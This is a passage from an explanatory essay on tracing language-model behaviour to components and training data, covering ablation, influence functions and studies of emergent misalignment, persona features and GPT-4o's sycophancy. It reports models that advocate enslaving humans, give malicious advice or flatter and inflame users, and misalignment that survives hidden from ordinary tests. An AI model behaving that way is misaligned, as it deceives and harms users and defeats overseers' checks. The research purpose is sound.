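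The full circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one. The team built sets of heads by repeatedly adding the head that most increased the gap between the circuit and the model. Some of these sets produced a gap as large as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of the sets had no obvious meaning, so it is hard to know what the circuit was missing.

Nobody can test every set of heads, because the 26 heads in the circuit have about 67 million subsets and the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about $2 × 10^{43}$. Testing only pairs of the 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations on every prompt, but no pair contains all three name-movers. Testing every set of three would take 487,344 ablations per prompt.

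Mueller suggests building sets one component at a time, as Wang and colleagues did. This works well for preemption, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and see which others take over. It may not work for overdetermination, because removing the first of two overdetermining heads has no effect, so researchers have no reason to try removing the second as well.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about what researchers miss. To find a circuit, researchers only need to know which components are important, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Since self-repair is usually incomplete, removing these components should still have a noticeable effect. In our example, a researcher with a cut-off of 0.2 would keep head A, but one with a cut-off of 1 would not. Mueller worries that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than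 others. If so, researchers would consistently overlook the same kinds of mechanism.

How much effort to spend on finding backups also depends on the question being asked. A backup that contributed nothing doesn't help explain why the model answered "Mary" on this occasion. But engineers who want to disable a dangerous behaviour need to know about the backups, because removing only the active components may leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

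### Holding other components fixed

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause offers a way to credit Suzy's throw without crediting Billy's. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, explain the modified version of the definition. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome would not have happened if we had changed the event while holding some set of other variables at their actual values. This set can be empty.
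- The event includes nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

In the preemption case, Suzy's rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw would pass the same test only if we supposed that Suzy's rock missed, but it actually hit.

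*The Hydra Effect* suggests using this framework to decide which components are responsible for an output. In our first example, B actually contributed 0. If we hold B's contribution at 0 and remove A, $L$ falls from 3 to 0, so A was a cause of the right answer. Removing B makes no difference whether or not we hold A fixed, so B wasn't a cause. In the capped example, neither head alone meets the second condition, but the two together do, so the pair is a cause. The definition also gives the natural answer about the hiker, that ducking was a cause of survival and the boulder was not.

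However, the result depends on which variables the causal graph includes. If the graph records who threw and whether the bottle broke, but not whose rock hit it, we can't hold Billy's miss fixed, so the two throws look equally causal. Similarly, if a graph treats an attention layer as a single variable, we can't use it to tell which head caused the behaviour.

We also have to choose what to hold fixed. In the earlier network that computed $x + a + b$, $a$ was 5 and $b$ was −5, so they cancelled. Suppose $b$ now responds to $a$ and always equals $-a$. If $x$ is 1, the output is 1, and setting $a$ to 0 doesn't change it because $b$ also becomes 0. But if we hold $b$ at its actual value of −5 and set $a$ to 0, the output becomes −4. According to the definition, $a$ is a cause of the output being 1, even though setting it to 0 makes no difference when $b$ can respond.

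If we rejected this answer because the network never combines an $a$ of 0 with a $b$ of −5, we would also have to reject the test in our first example. To show that A supplied the answer there, we had to make both heads inactive, which the network never does on that prompt either. Whether to hold a component fixed therefore depends on what we want to know. We should hold the backup fixed to find out which head supplied the answer, and let it respond to find out whether the model would have answered differently without that head.

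## Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

Training stages can depend on each other, just as components can. For example, a developer might pretrain a language model on text that includes stories about swindlers, fine-tune it on bad investment tips, and find that it gives crooked financial advice in 20 per cent of its answers. To learn which stage caused this, the developer could train three more models, replacing the stories, the tips or both with the same amount of harmless text.

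| | Harmless fine-tuning | Bad tips in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No swindler stories in pretraining | 0% | 0% |
| Swindler stories in pretraining | 0% | 20% |

Both ingredients are necessary, because removing either one brings the rate down to 0 per cent. But which one looks like the cause depends on the baseline. If we start with the model that had only the stories, adding the tips raises the rate by 20 points, so the tips look like the cause and the stories like background. If we start with the model that had only the tips, the roles are reversed. If we start with the model that had neither, adding just one ingredient doesn't change the rate.

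We could divide the credit by averaging over the two orders in which we might add the ingredients. In either order, the first adds 0 points and the second adds 20, so each ingredient gets 10. This even split doesn't show that the effect requires both ingredients. The split would be the same if each added 10 points on its own, but removing the tips would then leave a rate of 10 per cent instead of 0.

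The developer therefore needs all four models to understand what happened, preferably with several copies of each trained from different random seeds. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining even once, so most have to work with the bottom row or estimate what retraining would show.

### Estimating influence without retraining

The most direct form of data attribution is to remove one training example and train again, but a model trained on a billion documents would need a billion more training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Barez and colleagues derive them roughly as follows:

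1. Assume that training found the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average error on the training examples. At this minimum, the gradient of the average error is zero.
2. Give one example, $z$, a little extra weight, $\epsilon$. The minimum moves slightly, to a point where the gradient of the new total is zero.
3. Work out how fast the weights move as $\epsilon$ grows:

$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$

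4. Multiply by how strongly the behaviour we care about, $M$, depends on the weights:

$I(z) = -\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the error on the example, and $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error curves around the minimum. If it curves sharply, even a small change in the weights would make the model noticeably worse on other examples, so the weights move less.

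For example, suppose a model with a single weight, $w$, is trained to match the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The error on each number $y$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w - y)^2$, so training sets $w$ to the average, 3. For the 6, the gradient is $3 - 6 = -3$, and $H$ is 1, so the formula predicts that $w$ rises by 3 per unit of $\epsilon$. Each example counts for a third of the average, so removing the 6 means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/3$. The formula therefore predicts that $w$ will fall by 1, to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the fall, because it assumes a tiny change and we removed a third of the data.

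Large networks are harder to handle because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and $H$ often has no usable inverse. Bae and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for the weights that best reflect the extra emphasis on $z$ while staying close to the trained model's weights and predictions. This replaces $H$ with a matrix that always has an inverse but is still enormous. For one layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the relevant block has a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC replaces the block with two matrices that have two million entries in total, and researchers have used a refined version on models with billions of weights.

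In another method, datamodels, researchers retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the behaviour from the presence or absence of each example. Applied to our four models, the regression would attribute 10 percentage points to each ingredient and predict a rate of −5 per cent for the model with neither. If the rate rises in proportion to the amount of each ingredient, an influence function calculated at the model with both would attribute about 20 points to each. Neither method would show that the behaviour requires both ingredients together.

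A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that the model produced. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of an output that also appear in the training data. This works well for memorised facts, but Barez and colleagues point out that it can't explain how a model combined several sources in a translation or a poem. Even an exact match doesn't show that the model would have written something else if it hadn't been trained on that document.

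### Two questions about one example

*Position* distinguishes two questions that studies of data attribution often confuse. The first is how a behaviour would change if we altered the data, shuffled it and trained again. The second is how each example affected this particular model in the actual training run. The answers can differ because examples that a model sees later tend to have more influence.

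Suppose a weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its training data. If the data is 4 and then 8, the weight moves to 2 and then to 5. Without the 8, it would have stayed at 2, so the 8 contributed 3. If the 8 had come first, the weight would have ended at 4. It would still have ended at 2 without the 8, so the 8 would have contributed 2. The 8's average contribution over both orders is 2.5.

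A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know the data's average effect, but someone investigating why one model gave a customer dangerous advice is more interested in what happened in that model's training.

Datamodels help with the developer's question, while TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints, is closer to the investigator's. At each checkpoint, TracIn compares the direction in which a training example pushes the weights with the direction that would reduce the model's error on a test example. It multiplies how closely they match by the size of the training step, then adds up the results across checkpoints. This avoids computing the Hessian, but it can miss what happened between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that, for all these methods, errors can build up over a training run, results vary between runs, and the largest models still seriously strain memory and computing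 power.

### Which examples build an attention head

Researchers can also trace individual components, such as neurons and attention heads, to training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) adapted the influence formula to attention heads. It replaced $M$ with a measure of how well a head performs its function, and used only the gradients for that head's weights. This gives each training example a score for its influence on the head.

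The influence scores were tested by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. Blocking the updates from the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the data, made the heads form more slowly or less strongly. Repeating those examples made the heads form faster. Blocking or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

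Many of the influential examples looked like rubbish, such as "Aczg" repeated many times, or code with the same tags on every line. The repetition makes sense because induction heads predict repeated sequences. The developmental studies had shown when the heads appeared but hadn't identified the texts that helped form them.

However, the models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the team blocked or repeated the influential examples. The heads also continued to develop when the team blocked 95 per cent of all examples during part of this period, so no small set of documents was necessary for the heads to exist. The influential examples mostly determined how quickly the heads formed. They help explain why a model has strong induction heads at step 1,500 rather than step 2,000, but are much less useful for explaining why it has them at all.

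The models' ability to learn from context rose and fell with the induction heads, which supports the idea that the heads contribute to it. But repetitive text might also improve that ability in another way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such confounders. Their scores also count only a document's direct effect on an induction head's own weights, so they would miss a document that strengthens the head indirectly, by improving the earlier head that supplies its information. The team also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them to check the results.

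The method in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) could link a refusal to the fine-tuning examples that contributed to it. It builds a simple linear model of how selected internal features affect the tendency to refuse, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changes that linear model. If this works reliably, an engineer could find which examples taught a model to connect dangerous chemicals with refusal, and could then describe part of the internal mechanism and where it came from.

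### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They test for it by asking the model eight open-ended questions and having another language model score the answers.

To attribute a model's misalignment to insecure code, we have to compare the model with one that had similar training without the security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this for open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training each separately on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. Not every model became misaligned. Models that were better aligned to begin with tended to deteriorate more, so the effect of fine-tuning depended partly on the results of earlier training stages. The paper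 also repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o, where insecure code increased misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a broader alignment test.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 medical, legal or security examples. Each dataset had one version with sound answers and another with subtly harmful ones. Models trained on the sound version gave at most one misaligned answer in 240 (0.42 per cent), compared with between 16.67 and 35 per cent of answers from models trained on the harmful version.

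Each pair of models had the same pretraining, the same subject and the same amount of fine-tuning, so the harmful advice is the obvious cause of the difference in their behaviour. The exact rates are a little uncertain because the study used only one random seed and a language model as the judge.

### The persona behind the advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds an internal explanation. It used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to identify a feature in GPT-4o called the "toxic persona" latent. In the pretraining data, this latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations with the chat model, it activated on jailbreak prompts that tried to change the assistant's character.

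Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in open models. They measured how much more active each feature was in the misaligned version of a model than in the aligned one, selected about 30 promising features per model, and pushed activations along each feature's direction. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62.08 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also become more active almost never had this effect. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 reduced misalignment to about 1 per cent in the models trained on harmful advice.

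However, fine-tuning may have worked through something other than the selected features. Only a fifth of them produced misalignment, and those that had become most active during fine-tuning weren't the most effective. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at producing misalignment did not remove it across all three subjects.

Weakening a feature in a misaligned model gives better evidence that the model relies on it. But the team subtracted a fixed amount from the activations, which could push the feature below its normal level. A closer test of the causal path would set the feature to its value in the aligned model on the same text, then measure how much of the misalignment disappears.

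If the base model already had these features, pretraining presumably created them. Vetter and colleagues looked for possible sources in a million web documents. The text that activated the features most strongly included stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. However, the models' actual pretraining data was not public, so the team used a similar collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

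The team then fine-tuned models on some of the documents. Cleaned-up versions of the human-written text produced at most 4.58 per cent misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When a language model turned the same documents into new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.42 per cent, with far less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 3.96 per cent in the same model. So both the content of the documents and the form in which the model received it affected the rate of misaligned answers.

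Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, without having to teach the persona. Lindsey and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for refusals, in which fine-tuning connects categories of harm that the model had already learned.

This is plausible, but the experiments cover only the bottom row of our first table. Filling in the top row would require pretraining a model without this kind of text and then fine-tuning it on harmful advice, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to do. Their unsuccessful fine-tuning on human-written documents is only weak evidence against an origin in pretraining, because text that helps create a feature early on may have little effect once the feature exists.

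### What each account lets us predict and change

Suppose a hospital group has fine-tuned ten models on the same harmful medical advice. The group can predict from the training data that all ten are at risk, and it can avoid the problem in an eleventh by correcting the advice. But it can't tell from the data which of today's answers will be harmful, and correcting the data won't repair the existing models without more training.

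If the group also knows about the persona features, it can monitor them as each model answers and weaken them when necessary. It might also catch harmful answers caused by a jailbreak prompt rather than the medical advice. But if it knows only about the features, it could easily buy the same bad data again.

Knowing what a model was trained on can also help predict failures that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, then tested them on questions with and without a coding context, such as a web application template. A company that tested only ordinary questions might think it had solved the problem, but knowing about the insecure code would give it a reason to test programming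 questions too.

Researchers can also use internal features to choose training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes earlier work that used directions for particular personas to identify fine-tuning data that would make a model adopt those personas. The paper combines such directions with influence functions to improve accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe research in which a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted its alignment afterwards. In these cases, the account of a model's internals helps explain why the same data might damage one model more than another.

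### A distal explanation without a mechanism

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong entirely in terms of training and testing, without mentioning any feature or circuit.

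The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

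This is a reasonable explanation of why the new version was more sycophantic than the old one. Based on it, OpenAI could return to the earlier version, reconsider its rewards and start testing for sycophancy before each release.

The evidence that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy is stronger than the evidence for any single change in it. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and did not describe an experiment that removed each change separately. Even that experiment could mislead. If the changes caused sycophancy only in combination, as the swindler stories and investment tips did, removing any one of them from the full update might stop it, making each look solely responsible. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but would require eight models for just three changes.

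An internal account might have shown whether flattery and encouraging anger came from the same feature, which would matter to engineers trying to reduce one without affecting the other. But OpenAI didn't need to know this to restore the old model. Its first remedy, on the Sunday after the release, was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This didn't require new weights, and was meant to reduce the problem while OpenAI prepared to withdraw the update. OpenAI's first public post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to both training and system prompts.

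### When outputs become training data

Reinforcement learning trains a model on ratings of its own answers, so an output at one step is a cause of the weights at the next. This makes it an exception to our discussion so far, which has mostly treated training as happening before a model produces any outputs.

Suppose a model flatters users in 10 per cent of its answers, and each round of training doubles the odds of flattery because users rate it highly. After four rounds, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64 per cent of answers. A model that started at 1 per cent would reach only about 14 per cent. If a model never flattered users, the reward system would have no flattery to reinforce.

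If pretraining gave a model a fawning persona, reinforcement learning could amplify it even though the reward system had access only to the model's answers. An explanation of the trained model's flattery may therefore have to include the activations that produced flattering answers during training. Vetter and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment, including one with seemingly harmless rewards.

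Giving each version of the weights its own variable avoids a causal loop, as it does with the generations of peacocks and peahens. The final weights and the prompt together still screen off everything earlier from a later output.

Data attribution is harder when the model writes its own training examples, because the standard influence formula assumes a fixed list. If we removed one flattering answer from the first round, the model might write different answers in the second, and we would have to decide whether to count those differences as part of the removed answer's influence. Holding the later answers fixed, like holding a backup component fixed, would measure only the removed answer's direct contribution.

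Deployed models can also influence their successors. When a ChatGPT user gives an answer a thumbs up, the answer can affect the rewards used to train the next update.

### When weights change during use

The distinction between training and running a model would be even less clear if the model kept learning after its release. For example, it might update its weights every night using that day's conversations. A question asked on Monday could then be part of the prompt for that day's answer and also part of the training data that affects Tuesday's answers.

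If conversations altered a model's weights, we could still explain a single answer by the weights at that moment. But we could no longer assume that Monday's answer and Tuesday's came from the same weights. When comparing the two, we would have to treat the weights as a possible difference-maker rather than a background condition, along with the conversations that altered them.

Vetter and colleagues note that filtering pretraining data may become less useful if future models learn continually. A developer could remove every harmful document before release, and users could still supply similar material later. An investigator would then need to know when the model produced an answer and have a record of its updates up to that point.

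### When a prompt does the work of training

Some behaviours can come from either a prompt or fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues cite research by Afonin and colleagues (2026) in which a narrow set of examples in the prompt led to broad misalignment without any change to the weights. We therefore can't conclude from a bad answer alone that fine-tuning caused it. To test the cause, we could run the same model without the suspicious part of the prompt, and run the model from before fine-tuning with it.

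Prompts can also change what a model learns from its training data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shows that prompting a model to show an unwanted trait during training can suppress the trait later, when the prompt is absent. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may be less likely to become careless or malicious in general if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. One plausible explanation is that the request already accounts for the flaws, so training pushes the model less towards a broader change in behaviour.

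A prompt and a training stage may act through the same internal feature. Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever a persona feature reaches a value of 5. The feature is normally at 1, and either harmful fine-tuning or a jailbreak prompt alone raises it to 6. If nothing else differs, the later layers respond in the same way, so an explanation that starts with the feature is the same in both cases.

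With both the fine-tuning and the prompt, the feature reaches 11. Removing either one leaves it at 6, which is still enough for harmful advice, so a but-for test would identify neither as a cause. An engineer who deleted the prompt and saw another harmful answer might conclude that the prompt was harmless, although the prompt would produce harmful advice even without the fine-tuning.
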